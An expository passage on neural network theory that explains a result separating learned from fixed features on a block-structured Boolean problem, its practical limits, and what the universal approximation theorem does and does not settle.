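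In Barzilai's problem, the input consists of m blocks of m² bits each. The answer is yes if, in at least one block, certain bits have certain required values, and the learner knows neither the bits nor the values. A method with fixed features computes a list of p functions of the input and takes the sign of their weighted sum. Fixed features can represent every target of this kind, since one feature for each possible input is enough, but p must grow exponentially with m, to at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

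The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training makes a single gradient step on the hidden layer and then adjusts only the output weights. After the gradient step, some hidden units count how many bits in a block take values from a set that the training examples have picked out. The output layer can approximate the target well by combining these counts. For a fixed error rate, the total time is at most exponential in m^(2/3) log² m, so it is far below 2^(cm) for large m.

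The theorem proves that learned features can outperform fixed ones, but it does not show how much they help in practice. Ignoring constants, m^(2/3) ln² m is smaller than m only when m exceeds about 24 million, and the input then has about 10²² bits. Very wide networks of the kind that the neural tangent kernel describes also lack the advantage, because their features stay almost fixed.

### The question that universality settles

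Nielsen's conclusion is modest and sound. Universality "takes off the table" the question of whether a neural network can compute a particular function, provided that the function is continuous and "compute" means approximate. He writes that the right question is how to compute the function well. He compares the result to the universality of NAND gates, simple logic gates that can be combined to compute every Boolean function. Neither proof gives a practical method for building a network or circuit.

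It is worth checking whether a type of network is universal, because some are not. More units and better training will not help a z² network with one hidden layer fit a zigzag, or a logistic network without biases fit x² between −1 and 1. With logistic units that have biases, an engineer can rule out lack of universality as the cause of a poor fit and look at the width, the training and the data instead. Zhao calls universal approximation "a necessary sanity check" in this sense. The check applies to networks that may grow without limit, so it does not establish whether 100 hidden units are enough, which depends on the target.
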